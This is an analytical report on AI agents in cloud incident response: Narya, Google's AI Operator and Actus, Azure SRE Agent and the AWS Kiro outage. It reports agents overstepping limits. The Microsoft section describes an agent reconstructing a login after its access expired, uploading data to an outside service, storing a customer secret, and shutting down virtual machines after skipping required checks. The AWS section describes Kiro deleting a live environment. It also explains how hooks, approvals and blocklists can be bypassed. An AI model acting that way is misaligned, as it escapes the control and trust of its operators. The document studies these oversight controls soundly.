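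Suppose ten servers got response A and had 5 interruptions in total, while ten others got response B and had 8. B will then produce the lower draw, and so be chosen, for about 21% of new servers. With ten times as much data and the same averages, B's share falls to about 0.4%. (The counts are invented, but the shares follow from the formula.) Old results gradually lose weight and count for almost nothing after about three months, so the distributions can adjust as the servers change.

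A share of 0.4% is too small to show that B has become the better choice. Narya can therefore reserve a minimum share of cases for each response, and the engineers found that exploring with 5% to 10% of cases worked best. For one input/output fault, doing nothing looked slightly better at first, but in late March 2020 moving the virtual machines became better, and the algorithm switched. Nobody knew what had changed in the system, but Narya was still collecting results for both responses because of the minimum share.

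Levy and colleagues report on Narya's fifteen months in production. In March 2020, across nine experiments, Narya reduced interruptions by about 26% compared with the old policy. Knowing the best response for each fault from the start would have reduced them by 35%. These figures cover only interruptions from the hardware problems that Narya targets. The researchers calculated them by measuring the old response's effect where Narya still tested it and projecting that effect onto all servers. This baseline can mislead, as it did in July 2020, when the apparent reduction jumped because a firmware change caused one rule to flag many healthy servers, which the old policy would have handled badly. The researchers corrected for this, reasoning that engineers would have fixed the old policy.

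Outdated rules in Narya flagged too many servers in a short time, and a change in the format of some signals broke part of its input. The count of interruptions missed some harm to customers, so engineers began to monitor support tickets as well. People continued to analyse the experiments and update the system.

Microsoft has since built a larger system, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection, on top of Narya. It has been in operation since 2024 and also takes each server's circumstances into account when it chooses a response. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, credit it with a further drop of more than 36% in reboots, but they do not describe the comparison behind that number. If Azure cannot move a virtual machine automatically, it asks the customer to redeploy the machine before a deadline. *Deoxys* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues,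 2024) describes another Microsoft system, which recommends responses for unhealthy servers based on statistical estimates of cause and effect.

### Would the same grounds support a language-model agent?

The old policy already ran automatically, so Narya did not replace an engineer's approval of each decision. It added the ability to choose between responses, separately for each type of fault. When the bandit algorithm had too few results for a fault, Narya fell back on default probabilities. Automatic indexing did replace a person's approval, but only for one kind of change, which the service could check and undo.

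In both systems, the short list of actions let engineers consider the worst case of each action in advance and build up a record of its results. A language-model agent, such as Microsoft's later Azure SRE Agent, could also be limited to a fixed list, but the right action is most likely to be missing from the list in a new kind of outage. An agent that writes its own commands may never take exactly the same action twice, so it builds up no record for any of them.

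Narya took 10 to 30 days to observe each result, whereas during an outage it is clear within minutes whether the service has recovered. However, the agent may not have caused the recovery. GitHub's network break in 2018 ended by itself after 43 seconds, so an agent that had restarted something after 40 seconds would have appeared to fix it.

A control group could separate the two, but it needs many similar cases. Although Narya handled hundreds to thousands of requests a day, its randomised comparisons took a median of about 30 days to reach a clear result. Suppose the first mitigation fails in 50% of incidents when engineers choose it and in 37% when an agent does, about the same proportional improvement as Narya's. A standard trial would need about 230 incidents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one serious incident a week, the trial would take almost nine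 years. It is therefore unsurprising that Zhao and colleagues found no controlled production results for either of the two language-model systems in their survey that can make changes.

Some incidents provide their own comparison group. The payment agent could roll back four of the thirty copies that run the new version, leave the rest alone and compare the two groups' memory use ten minutes later. It should pick the four at random. If it picks the slowest four, they will probably improve a little even without the rollback, because some of them were slow by chance. This approach fails when the faulty component has no other copies, as with the empty DNS record at AWS.

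The two systems differ in how far they can undo a mistake. Removing an index leaves the customer's data untouched. Narya can return a server to use but cannot undo an interruption, so it relies more on limits. It caps how many servers in a cluster one rule can block at once, and engineers can forbid certain responses for certain faults. An agent can work under similar limits when it handles a new kind of outage.

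A good record on familiar incidents is weaker evidence of how an agent will handle unfamiliar ones. The operating-system restart passed its offline tests and then failed on all 51 servers, and Wu and colleagues note that machine-learning detectors of slow queries often do poorly on databases they were not trained on. An agent may reason about unfamiliar faults better than either of these, but its owner would have to test it on such faults to show that. Until then, an agent with no record on a fault can do as Narya does and fall back to a default, such as the restarts permitted in the payment outage.

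## Google's AI Operator

AI Operator is a language-model agent at Google. When an alert arrives, it chooses what data to examine, looks for the cause and selects a remedy, whereas Microsoft's Narya picks from a handful of responses that engineers assembled in advance. In minor incidents, AI Operator also applies the remedy without human approval. The fullest account of it is the white paper by Papapanagiotou and colleagues, which Google published in May 2026. In an accompanying blog post, Malesevic and Heiser, who co-wrote the paper, say Google sees no need to replace ordinary automation that already works, so agents are meant for the incidents that fixed rules handle badly.

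### Five levels and four promotions

Google grades its agents from L0 to L4 by which parts of an incident they handle.

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves | Acts | Directs several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Automation | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Automation | Automation | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Automation | Automation | Person | Automation | Person |
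| L3, high | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Person |
| L4, full | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation | Automation |

The original table and the text around it don't fully agree. The table has a column called "Mitigate" where the text has "Approve", and one called "Self Direct" where the text has "Multi-Step Resolution". The text makes more sense, because "Mitigate" would mean that a person mitigates an L2 incident while automation acts on production. Monitoring at L0 is automatic in the table, but people do all L0 work in the text.

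L1 covers both the advice stage and the read-only investigation stage. L2 is approved action, L3 is bounded automatic action and L4 is self-directed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues set a requirement for each promotion:

- **L0 to L1:** tools for automatic monitoring and investigation exist, and engineers use them.
- **L1 to L2:** engineers have more confidence that the system proposes correct actions, and there is a safe way to carry them out.
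- **L2 to L3:** the system has shown high precision and reliability in well-defined scenarios, and robust safety controls are in place.
- **L3 to L4:** the system can handle complex, changing situations from start to finish, beyond single predefined actions.

Google calls this policy progressive authorization. An agent needs human approval at first and gains autonomy only for specific kinds of incident, after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" on cases whose answers experts have verified. The requirements contain no numbers and don't identify who approves a promotion. Statistical significance also depends on the rate the agent must beat. Getting 97 of 100 cases right is strong evidence that an agent is right more than 90% of the time, but weak evidence that it is right more than 95% of the time.

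Google treats L2 as mostly temporary. Engineers use it to watch the safety checks until they trust them. After that, an agent returns to L2 only when a check fails.

### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the payment service with the memory leak ran at Google. When the alert fires at 14:30, a read-only system called AI Alert has about two minutes to attach context to it, such as recent releases, related anomalies and similar past incidents.

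AI Operator then starts several investigations at once. One might search the logs while another compares memory use across the forty copies and a third checks the services that payments depends on. In a complicated incident, it can start further agents for deeper analysis. It uses examples of how experts investigated similar incidents to guide its reasoning, and it can also consult the service's playbook and instructions for particular mitigations. Google limits the text in each step because a language model can lose track or invent facts during a long investigation. The engineer on call can follow the reasoning on a shared page and comment on any step or redirect it.

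If the investigation goes well, AI Operator identifies the 14:00 release as the cause and chooses a rollback to a specific earlier version. An engineer must approve the rollback if Google considers the operation critical. In a minor incident, AI Operator proceeds without approval.

It then waits for a set period. If the alert clears, its work is finished. If not, it investigates again and forms a new plan. When it can't find the cause, or the situation falls outside its safe limits, it hands the incident to an engineer and posts its whole investigation in the incident tool.

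A cleared alert is weak evidence of recovery. If AI Operator had restarted the payment service instead, the alert would have cleared only until the memory filled up again. With a short waiting period, AI Operator would have finished before that happened.

The second attempt also makes AI Operator's level hard to determine. Under Google's definitions, people handle multi-step resolution at L3, and a system that tries another mitigation after the first one fails is at L4. Papapanagiotou and colleagues place AI Operator at L2 and L3, but they don't say whether it may carry out a second remedy in a minor incident without approval.

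Another Google tool, Gemini CLI, keeps an engineer in charge between attempts. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated incident in which an engineer approves a restart, but it fails. The agent finds that no other job in the same cluster is failing, which suggests that the cause is in the program or its configuration. The engineer directs the agent to the relevant code, and in under two minutes the agent finds an error in a recent configuration change. It writes a correction, which the engineer has to review and submit.

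### Actus, the gateway to production

AI Operator cannot run commands on production directly. It must send every proposed change to a gateway called Actus, which checks the change and controls its execution. Google also calls this gateway the "Actuation Agent" and the "Mitigation Safety Verification Agent." Google's earlier service for automation could only approve or reject a request, but Actus can also refer it to a person.

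A request goes through these steps:

1. Actus gives the agent a list of the mitigation tools available to it, such as moving traffic elsewhere or adding capacity.
2. The agent submits the action it wants. Actus fills in the necessary details and turns the request into an exact plan.
3. Actus does a dry run, which predicts what the plan would change without changing anything.
4. It confirms that the action targets an open incident and checks for other actions in progress at the same time.
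5. If the agent has asked to act at L3 but the risk score is high or production is in an unusual state, Actus demotes the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval.
6. Once the action has started, Actus keeps checking whether it has succeeded or failed.

The risk assessment covers releases in progress, other incidents, the time of day and the service's error budget, which is the amount of failure its reliability target allows. Moving traffic away from one cluster is usually safe, but at a regional peak it could overload the clusters that receive the traffic, so Actus also checks spare capacity and applies a global rate limit. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas write that a rollback is also generally safe, but not while the service is receiving a new configuration.

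Because the demotion applies to one request, the same agent with the same diagnosis might act alone on a quiet night and need approval at the evening peak. This is more precise than giving the agent one fixed level. But its value depends on how well the score reflects the real danger, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues publish neither a formula nor a threshold.

An action could pass every check and still be the wrong one. For example, AI Operator might misdiagnose an incident and ask to restart a healthy service with plenty of spare capacity. The restart would do little damage, but the real fault would continue during the wait that follows. A dry run can also go out of date before the action starts, as the age check did in the AWS outage. The check for concurrent actions reduces this risk, but it may miss a change an engineer makes by hand.

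For large outages, Actus has emergency controls that Google calls the "Red Button". Engineers can use them to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw L3 authority from every agent at once. Google requires that agent actions be easy to interrupt, which is harder for some actions than for others. A rollback stopped halfway leaves the payment service with some copies on each version, as in any gradual release, while a failover stopped halfway may leave a database with no primary.

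These controls deal with a risky moment or a general emergency. Google describes no rule for taking away an agent's L3 authority if it gradually gets worse at one kind of incident and makes repeated mistakes.

### Turning past responses into tests

To test an agent on past incidents, Google needed to know how engineers had resolved them, but it often had no record. In July 2025, in the Google podcast episode *The One With AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria*, software engineer Swapnil Haria said the company might have 1,000 incidents a day. He said it didn't know how the on-call engineer had fixed 99% of them, and that the logs and charts needed for a test might last only 20 or 30 days. By these rough figures, Google gained about 10 usable incidents a day and had 200 to 300 at any one time.

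Google now has a system called IRM-Analyzer that uses chat messages, incident notes and typed commands to build a timeline of what engineers did during an incident and which explanations they considered. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, Google's software also suggests what the mitigation was, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This adds little work, but a tired engineer may accept a plausible suggestion that is wrong, and the mistake then enters the data that Google trusts most.

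Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade the resulting answers as bronze, silver or gold. Automatic rules of thumb generate the bronze answers. Programs also generate the silver answers, but Google calibrates these against expert-verified answers and sets a minimum quality. Human experts verify the gold answers. Google selects incidents for expert review by stratified sampling, drawing some from each of several groups so that common faults don't dominate the sample.

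Bronze answers alone can make an agent look worse or better than it is. Suppose an agent is right in 95% of incidents and the bronze answers are right in 90%. If their errors are unrelated, the agent will match the bronze answer about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90). But if the agent and the labelling program both tend to blame the latest release, each mistake they share counts as a success. Google uses the gold answers to estimate how far the precision measured against bronze answers is from the true precision.

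Every night, Google tests its agents on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release a new version. A language model grades the investigation, including the reasoning and the choice of tools. A fixed script scores the proposed mitigation and accepts only an exact match with the gold answer. In the payment incident, "roll back" alone would count as wrong, because a correct answer must name the program and the version.

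The program calculates precision and recall. If an agent proposes a mitigation in 80 of 100 incidents and 60 of its proposals match, its precision is 75% (60 of 80) and its recall is 60% (60 of 100). Precision matters more for automatic action because an engineer still handles the incident when the agent makes no proposal, but a wrong proposal may go straight to production.

Exact matching prevents an agent from getting credit for vague advice, but it also fails an agent that chooses a different version that would have worked equally well, and passes one that repeats an engineer's poor choice. The tests also cannot show what would have happened after a different action, such as a restart when the engineer rolled the service back. They are therefore better evidence for promotion to L3 than to L4, where an agent has to react to the results of its own actions.

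The number of verified cases limits which actions an agent can qualify for. Suppose experts check 200 incidents and find that the agent was wrong in 10. The 95% confidence interval for its error rate then runs from 2.4% to 9%. An error rate in that range is acceptable for restarting the payment service but not for an action that could corrupt payment records, so it makes sense to start with minor incidents.

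### What Google's figures measure

Most of the published results come from tools that help engineers investigate incidents. Google reports these results as changes in mean time to mitigate, the average time until an incident stops causing harm, but does not give the times themselves.

Incident Hypothesis, a tool that gives the engineer one likely cause and suggests how to verify it, produced the smallest improvement, but the evidence for it is the strongest. In an A/B test, which compares cases with and without the tool, Papapanagiotou and colleagues found that it reduced mean time to mitigate by 10%.

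They report a reduction of about 44% from Investigation Dashboards, which collect the relevant charts, similar incidents and playbook entries on one page. The dashboards also run automatic checks, including more than a hundred that product teams wrote for their own services. The 44% covers only "supported incidents", and the comparison behind it is unclear. Teams may have written checks for the faults they understood best, which engineers could already fix quickly. Automatic anomaly detection also almost tripled the number of findings, a 195% increase, but a finding may be a false lead.

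Another tool, Detectr, looks for signs of outages in social media complaints, support requests and forum posts. Google credits it with saving customers hundreds of hours of disruption in total, through earlier detection and better understanding of problems.

The main figure for AI Operator is that it has run in thousands of incidents. This count includes failures and cases in which a person made the decision. It may also be a small share of all incidents. If Google had 1,000 incidents a day, 10,000 runs would be less than 3% of a year's total. The white paper includes one incident that AI Operator resolved and one that it misdiagnosed and failed to resolve. After the failure, a language model reviewed the agent's reasoning and filed a bug report with a plan for improving it.

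Google has not published the number of automatic actions, their error rate or a comparison of outcomes with and without them. It could probably make such a comparison much faster than most companies. The trial of first mitigations would take almost nine years at a company with one serious incident a week. Google has 1,000 incidents a day, and if only one in a hundred were suitable, the same trial would take 46 days.

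### How far automatic action has gone

In July 2025, Haria said on Google's podcast that the agents he worked on asked for human permission before changing anything in production. In January 2026, Carlesso and Medrano Llamas still described their agent as a copilot and thought letting it run production on its own was unsafe. They expected the need for approval to change as confidence in the agents grew. That month, in Google's *The One with Denia del Cid*, an engineer who builds AI tools for the company's database and analytics teams said her team had focused on tools that provide information and had only recently begun to explore automating some of the work, "maybe not fully 100% touching production".

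Matt Zelesko, the head of SRE at Google, was also cautious in the interview *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, which Google released on 26 May 2026. He encouraged engineers to experiment widely with agents for investigation, but said of mitigation that "we definitely want a human in the loop at this point". Two days later, Papapanagiotou and colleagues reported that AI Operator was already acting automatically in minor incidents, and Malesevic and Heiser wrote that Google's agents did so "in some cases". Zelesko may have left these cases out because they were so few, or Google may have recorded the interview some weeks earlier. Either way, automatic action by agents seems to have been an exception at Google in May 2026.

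The exact limits of the exception are also unclear. One rule covers critical operations and the other covers minor incidents, so both apply when a minor incident needs a critical operation. Google gives local capacity shortages and known, temporary task failures as examples of what it eventually wants agents to handle alone.

Later sources contain little about progress since then. In *Agents in Action*, the summary of a 2026 talk, Peetz and Medrano Llamas describe the goal of having agents handle a large share of routine work, such as capacity alerts and stuck releases, and name evaluation and safe operation among the main difficulties. InfoQ's *Ten Years On, Google Updates the SRE Book for the AI Era* (November 2026) reported that Google had announced a completely rewritten edition of its SRE book, with AI workloads among the subjects. One of the later episodes of Google's *SRE Prodcast*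 is an interview with four of the book's editors, partly about AI, but none of the episode descriptions mentions AI Operator.

### A fourfold rise in code changes

Google says it is automating mitigation because AI is speeding up software development. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect development to become four times as fast and want to keep the cost of operations steady. The fourfold increase is a target for the number of code changes, and Google had not yet measured the actual increase.

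If incidents increased fourfold along with code changes, and each took as much of an engineer's time as before, agents would have to handle three out of four alone to keep the human workload constant. If faster diagnosis instead cut the time engineers spend on each incident by 44%, their total workload would still be 2.24 times as large (4 × 0.56). Incidents may grow more slowly than code changes, however, because Google also plans automated checks that detect faults while a release is still spreading. The potential increase in workload explains why Google wants to give its agents more autonomy, but their readiness has to be judged from the tests.

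Frequent changes also make rollbacks riskier, so Google wants to use feature flags more. These are switches that turn off one part of a program without a new release. Google also wants AI to write and deploy patches during incidents. An agent would need much stronger evidence to deploy a patch without approval than to turn off a flag, because turning off a flag usually restores behaviour that engineers have already seen in production, while a patch written during an outage has not yet run there.

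Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that cannot keep up with this growth. They want engineers to design the limits on agents and verify test data. In the interview with Google, Zelesko wanted engineers to keep their knowledge of production, though perhaps at a more general level, and suggested that AI could help teach it. Malesevic and Heiser require a backup for every agent, either automated or manual, and contingency plans for when AI fails. A manual backup works only if engineers can still do the job. Actus also depends on their skill, because it sends them requests that are too risky for an agent to carry out alone.

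## Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is a product that Microsoft sells to its cloud customers, whereas Google's AI Operator works on Google's own services. Each customer therefore decides how much the agent may do alone, and Microsoft's default applies if the customer doesn't choose. The agent, which runs on a language model, picks up alerts, investigates them using logs, metrics and source code, and can then change Azure resources, for example by restarting an application or adding capacity.

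When the product became generally available in March 2026, Microsoft reported that its own teams had deployed more than 1,300 agents and that the agents had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents. It did not report how many of those mitigations a person had approved first.

### How the defaults changed

Microsoft's *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)* describes three modes available in the limited preview in mid-2025. In read-only mode the agent could inspect and advise, in review mode it needed approval for each change, and in autonomous mode it could make changes without approval. Microsoft told customers to select review mode. It opened the preview to everyone on 1 October 2025. In *Expanding the Public Preview of the Azure SRE Agent*, Jain (2025) wrote that by default the agent "never executes write actions on Azure resources without explicit human approval".

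The default later became more complicated, because customers can set a global mode for the agent and a separate mode for each response plan and scheduled task. A response plan defines which alerts the agent handles and how. A scheduled task, such as a daily health check, runs at set times. The table shows the defaults in three versions of Microsoft's documentation.

| Version | Global mode | Response plans | Scheduled tasks |
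|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2026 | Review, as an upper limit | Review | Autonomous |
| 14 June 2026 | Review, as a fallback | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| 26 October 2026 | Review, as a fallback | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The March version contradicted itself. When the global mode was review, plans and tasks could use only review, yet scheduled tasks were autonomous by default. Microsoft also wrote that most teams left the global mode at review and made a few trusted triggers autonomous, which that rule made impossible. By late May, a Microsoft tutorial listed autonomous as the default for response plans, and in June Microsoft described the global mode as a fallback for plans and tasks with no mode of their own. This removed the contradiction, but a customer can now leave the global mode at review, accept the default in a new response plan, and get an agent that changes production without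 asking for approval.

Microsoft's current documentation, *Run Modes*, keeps these defaults and still recommends review for production incidents. It adds the restriction that only an administrator can use the API to create a scheduled task with more autonomy than the global mode allows.

Microsoft's other guidance is also more cautious than the default. In one setup guide, Microsoft tells customers to switch their first response plan to review mode. In another post, it advises review mode for the two most severe classes of alert when they affect critical systems, although the post's own demonstration handles the second most severe class in autonomous mode. Customers also have to check the quickstart response plan that Microsoft creates when they first connect an incident platform. This plan runs alongside their own plans, which can cause the agent to process the same incident twice.

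Microsoft took the opposite approach with automatic indexing. In 2020, it stopped creating indexes by default for database owners who had never asked for automatic indexing. Microsoft has not explained why it made response plans autonomous. One possible reason is that a customer who writes a response plan has at least chosen to automate something, whereas a database owner may not have known that automatic indexing existed.

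Many customers still give the agent fewer permissions at first. An engineer writing on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog describes teams that are comfortable letting the agent read logs and configuration but not act on their servers. At its Ignite 2026 conference, Microsoft introduced an on-demand version for one Azure service that needs approval before it reads anything and cannot change resources.

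### How permission and run mode combine

The run mode determines whether the agent asks before acting, and its permissions determine which resources it can access. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two permission levels. Reader lets the agent inspect resources and query logs, and Privileged also lets it change certain types of resource. At either level, the agent can close alerts and update monitoring settings across a whole subscription (the account unit that contains a customer's resources), so Reader is not strictly read-only.

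For a change to an Azure resource, there are four cases, unless the customer has added further rules:

| Agent's own permission | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Asks for approval, then acts | Acts at once |
| Insufficient | Asks for approval, then asks to borrow a person's access | Asks to borrow a person's access |

The agent's mode does not affect read operations. The agent reads whatever its permissions allow and requests temporary access to anything else it needs.

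An autonomous agent with Reader permission therefore still has to wait for a person's approval before it can restart a service. Of the five stages, it is at the approved action stage, even though the setting is called autonomous. A customer who wants automatic restarts also has to grant the agent write permission.

Lending the agent an administrator's access is a bigger decision than approving an action. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the button label shows which one is being requested, "Approve action" or "Grant permissions". In a long investigation, one grant covers every operation in that task, and the administrator's access may extend well beyond the resources the team assigned to the agent. A team that chooses Reader for safety could therefore end up temporarily giving the agent more power than Privileged would have.

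Only administrators can approve actions or lend access. However, under Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, people in the Author role can create response plans, and the mode is one of the settings in a plan. Authors can therefore apparently create a plan that allows restarts without approval, even though they cannot approve a restart themselves.

In both modes, the agent's Azure command tool blocks commands that delete resources or involve the service that stores passwords and keys, and it respects locks that customers place on resources. But the ban on deletion does not cover stopping a virtual machine or opening a database to the internet.

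### Actions the buttons don't cover

The approve and deny buttons appear only for Azure infrastructure operations, such as Azure commands and changes to Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. Even in review mode, the agent can send an email, post in a Teams channel or query an outside data source without approval. An email can announce an outage that isn't happening, and a query can send confidential data to an outside service.

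Customers can control these actions with tool access policies, which are rules that match the names of tools and, for commands, their contents. The results depend on the run mode, as Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* sets out:

| Policy for the tool | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Does not run | Does not run |
| Allow | Runs | Runs |
| Ask | Waits for approval | Runs |

An "ask" rule thus has no effect in autonomous mode, where a customer might most want it. Any user can also override it in review mode by adding an "allow" rule for one conversation, because "allow" takes priority over "ask". Only "deny" rules work reliably in both modes, and only administrators can set them.

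In review mode, a customer can add an "allow" rule for restarts of the payment service, and the agent will still wait for approval before a rollback. To require approval for rollbacks but not restarts in autonomous mode, the customer needs a hook, which is a script or language-model prompt that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. A script that runs before a tool call can make the agent wait for a person's approval. It can also override every policy, including "deny", so only administrators may create hooks.

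Hooks are easy to get wrong. According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, an action goes ahead by default if a hook crashes. A language-model hook can reject an action but cannot send it to a person for approval. A hook attached to the main agent does not apply to the helper agents which that agent starts. A list of forbidden commands catches only the spellings on the list, so a rule against `rm -rf`, which erases a directory, misses the equivalent `rm -r -f`.

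Microsoft's own early example had a more basic fault. *Agent Hooks* (Suri, 2026) sets up a safety check to stop a database-repair agent from running commands such as deleting the database, but the check runs after each command has finished. Microsoft's current documentation warns that a hook at that point can withhold the result from the agent but cannot stop the action. Suri also wrote that the check would block firewall changes, but the script has no rule for them and allows any command it doesn't recognise.

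### Restricting the environment

By August 2026, Microsoft had decided that settings like these were not enough. Sanchit Mehta, an engineering manager at Microsoft, published an article titled *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment.* It describes four failures from the development and use of Azure SRE Agent:

- The agent's temporary access to GitHub expired during an early test. It read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new credentials for later.
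- It had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- It came across a password or key in a customer's code and included it in its investigation report. It also stored the secret in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
- Its instructions were to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which the shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

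None of these cases involved an attacker. Microsoft concluded that an agent will eventually do anything its environment permits and can get around any control it can inspect or change, so it moved the controls out of the agent's reach.

The agent's tools and the code it writes now run in their own small virtual machine, separate from the software that enforces the rules. This machine blocks outgoing connections by default, so the image upload would fail if the agent attempted it. The machine also holds no real credentials. When a tool needs to log in, it gets a placeholder, which a program outside the machine exchanges for a real credential that works for one operation at one destination. Microsoft is also testing a filter that removes passwords and keys from command output before the model receives it.

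Microsoft also restricts what each person can do through an agent shared by a team. The user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available in that session. Without this control, a junior user could act through the agent with an administrator's access, or teach it something that affects an administrator's later session.

These measures address the first three failures well. They do little about the fourth, because the agent was allowed to shut down virtual machines and did so by a legitimate route. For such cases, Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each action by what it does, what it affects, and whether the evidence for it is current. Low-risk actions proceed, and the others wait for a person. Google's Actus works similarly, but Microsoft describes the guard as the least settled part of its design.

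The guard has to judge evidence, which is the task the agent got wrong. A fixed rule would have been enough for the virtual machines. The shutdown tool could require five recent, successful check results before it runs. Such a rule works when people know in advance which checks an action needs. In an unfamiliar outage they may not know, and the guard's judgement may be no better than the agent's.

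Microsoft still restricts the agent, despite the article's title. It wrote in August that every production change currently needs human approval. This is hard to reconcile with response plans being autonomous by default, unless Microsoft was describing how it uses the agent on its own services. Microsoft also found gaps after the redesign, including an action it had blocked in one tool but the agent could still take through another.

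### Promotion after two to four weeks

Microsoft advises customers to start in review mode, watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch the triggers whose recommendations they always approve to autonomous mode. Customers therefore base the decision on the agent's track record, without the expert-checked test cases that Google uses for AI Operator. The strength of that evidence depends on how many cases the record includes.

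If an agent is wrong with probability *p*, the chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that bound is roughly 3/*n*. After 40 approvals without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%.

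An alert that fires once a day produces 14 to 28 cases in Microsoft's trial period, which puts the upper limit on the agent's error rate at roughly 20% with 14 cases and 10% with 28. That is about enough for restarting copies of the payment service, where acting alone was worthwhile at error rates of up to 20%. An alert that fires once a week produces at most four cases, and an agent that is wrong half the time gets four in a row right about 6% of the time. The 1,500 cases needed for an action that could corrupt payment records would take four years of daily alerts. It would be better to base the trial's length on a minimum number of cases than on a number of weeks.

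Rare, severe errors may not appear even in a long record. Suppose that one action in 200 corrupts payment records, with damage equal to 6,000 minutes of outage. The agent would have about a 22% chance of completing 300 actions without such an error, and the team might then promote it to automatic action. Each automatic action would cause average damage equal to 30 minutes of outage, compared with 12 minutes for asking a person.

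Selecting the triggers with perfect records adds another bias. If a team watches 20 triggers for ten cases each, and the agent is wrong 10% of the time on each, about seven will have perfect records by luck. The cases also may not be independent, since five restarts of the same leaking service in one week are closer to one case than to five.

The record also applies only to the conditions in which the agent built it. In the virtual-machine shutdown, for example, the agent relied on a past success when the logging service was gone, along with part of the evidence. A new version of the model or a change to the service could make an old record misleading in the same way. A promotion should therefore depend on stated conditions, such as working logs, and end when they no longer hold.

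Finally, an approved action can still be wrong. If the agent's error rate is *p* and the reviewer catches a share *k* of the errors, a run of approvals puts an upper limit only on *k* × *p*, the rate of errors that the reviewer notices. After 40 approvals by someone who catches half the errors, the agent could be wrong about 14% of the time. If the reviewer approves everything without reading it, the record contains no information about the agent's accuracy, and Microsoft's rule would promote every trigger. Teams should check whether each approved action fixed the fault and count those results instead of approvals.

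### What an approval is worth

Under the earlier rule, asking a person is worthwhile when *k* × *p* × *D* exceeds *c* × *t*. Suppose the agent is wrong 5% of the time and an answer takes 12 minutes. For a restart that does an hour's worth of damage when it is wrong, even a perfect reviewer prevents only 3 minutes of outage on average, so asking isn't worth it. For the action that could corrupt payment records, a perfect reviewer prevents 300 minutes, so asking is worthwhile if the reviewer catches more than one error in 25. Approval can therefore be worth keeping for dangerous actions even when reviewers are careless.

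It is much less certain how careless reviewers are. Budichenko, in *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a talk for engineers, asserted that human approval doesn't work because people rubber-stamp AI suggestions, but gave no data on how often they do. Microsoft's count of 35,000 mitigated incidents doesn't include the share of proposals that people denied. Even if it did, a high approval rate could mean either that the agent is good or that nobody is reading the proposals.

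In a Microsoft demonstration from February 2026, an application lost its connection to a database because someone had disabled public access to the database server. The agent restored the connection by re-enabling public access and adding a firewall rule. Microsoft wrote that this incident and another needed "just approval clicks". But an engineer who sees only the outage and the proposed fix cannot tell whether a security team had disabled public access on purpose.

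The agent could ask for approval less often. It can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident, and at 15 seconds each, approving 200 of them would take 50 minutes. Microsoft already lets the agent read without approval, and customers can add "allow" rules for commands they have checked, though each rule removes a chance to catch an error.

Another approach is to show the reviewer more information. Microsoft's sample request for a restart includes a warning of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. Suri's example goes further and rejects a diagnosis unless it names a specific cause, cites at least one measured number and lists exact steps. However, this only checks that the diagnosis is complete, and a wrong diagnosis can also contain precise numbers.

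In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent proposes restarting an application because its memory use has climbed for two hours, there has been no recent release, and a restart fixed a similar problem in January. After the restart, memory use falls from 94% to 42% and the agent marks the incident as resolved. If the cause is a leak, memory use will climb again. A prediction of how long memory use should stay down would have been more useful to the reviewer, because a later check could prove the prediction wrong.

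Microsoft's planned guard would decide whether to ask a reviewer based on risk, which fits the calculation above. Microsoft cites similar approaches at Meta and in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The main weakness is that the reviewer never sees actions the guard wrongly scores as safe, so someone would have to audit a sample of the automatic actions to find those mistakes.

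A team can measure how well its own reviewers catch the agent's mistakes. The agent's logs record each action and its result, so the team can compare how often people deny requests with how often approved actions fail. The team could also put deliberately wrong proposals into a test environment. If reviewers caught 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for *k* would run from 27% to 73%, which is imprecise but rules out both a perfect reviewer and one who catches almost nothing. Reviewers who know about the test may read more carefully while it lasts, so it would probably overstate how many mistakes they usually catch.

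## The AWS Cost Explorer interruption of December 2025

Customers of Azure SRE Agent set a mode that controls how much it may do alone, but at AWS in December 2025, the coding agent Kiro apparently gained authority over a live service without anyone deciding that it should. That service was Cost Explorer, which AWS customers use to see and manage their spending. Kiro, which AWS launched in July 2025, mainly writes software, but it can also run commands, and with the right credentials those commands can change production.

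### What each side accepts

The Financial Times reported the interruption in February 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and other resources that a program runs on. Amazon replied a day later that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

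| Point | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Kiro's part | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | A "coincidence that AI tools were involved" |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent work without intervention | An engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval by a second person | Normal for such changes, but not needed here | Mandatory since the event |
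| Second event | Another outage, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer | Did not happen in AWS |

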